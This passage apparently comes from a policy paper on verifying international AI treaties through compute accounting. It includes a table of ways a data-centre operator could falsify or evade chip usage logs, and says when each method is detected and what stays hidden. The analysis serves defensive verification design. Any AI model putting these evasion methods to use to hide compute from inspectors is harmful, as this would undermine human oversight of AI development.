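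According to the paper proposing the draft treaty, intelligence services could probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100s, but it is unclear whether anyone could find one with 1,000. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could reach the EU threshold in less than ten months.

Work that a registered chip's meter never counted doesn't appear in the log either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using sensors outside the chip to look for side effects of this work. Declared jobs might run more slowly than they should, or the chips might use more power than those jobs need. The effects of a small amount of uncounted work could still be indistinguishable from normal variation.

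The table assumes that each chip's protected memory holds its running total, unless the row says otherwise.

| What the operator does | What exposes it | How soon | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes or removes a record in the middle | Signatures, sequence numbers and the hash chain | Next check | Details of that record |
| Removes the newest records | Counter in the chip's signed reply | Next nonce | Details of those records |
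| Rolls back the log state, including the total | Counter value in the checkpoint | Next checkpoint | The exact amount of missing work |
| Rolls back the log state and the counter | An anchor beyond the restored point, or an inspection | Next checkpoint, or when an inspector picks the chip | Most of the work between anchors, period after period |
| Shows two verifiers different histories | Witnesses, or an exchange of checkpoints | Next exchange | Nothing, once they compare |
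| Cuts the power before each save | Charging ahead | Next start | Single events, such as a firmware change |
| Slows the clock or delays messages | Beacon values and anchors | Next anchor | The exact time within the possible range |
| Destroys a chip after using it | A missed anchor | Within one anchor period | Work since the last anchor |
| Reports a working chip as destroyed | A demand for the chip, or an expired licence | At the deadline or expiry | Work up to that point |
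| Signs false records with a stolen key | Inspection or electricity readings | When an inspector picks the chip, or when the readings conflict | Work up to that point |
| Uses chips outside the inventory | Nothing in the log; perhaps sales records or intelligence | Possibly never | All their work |
| Runs work that the meter doesn't count | Nothing in the log; perhaps electricity readings | Possibly never | All of that work |
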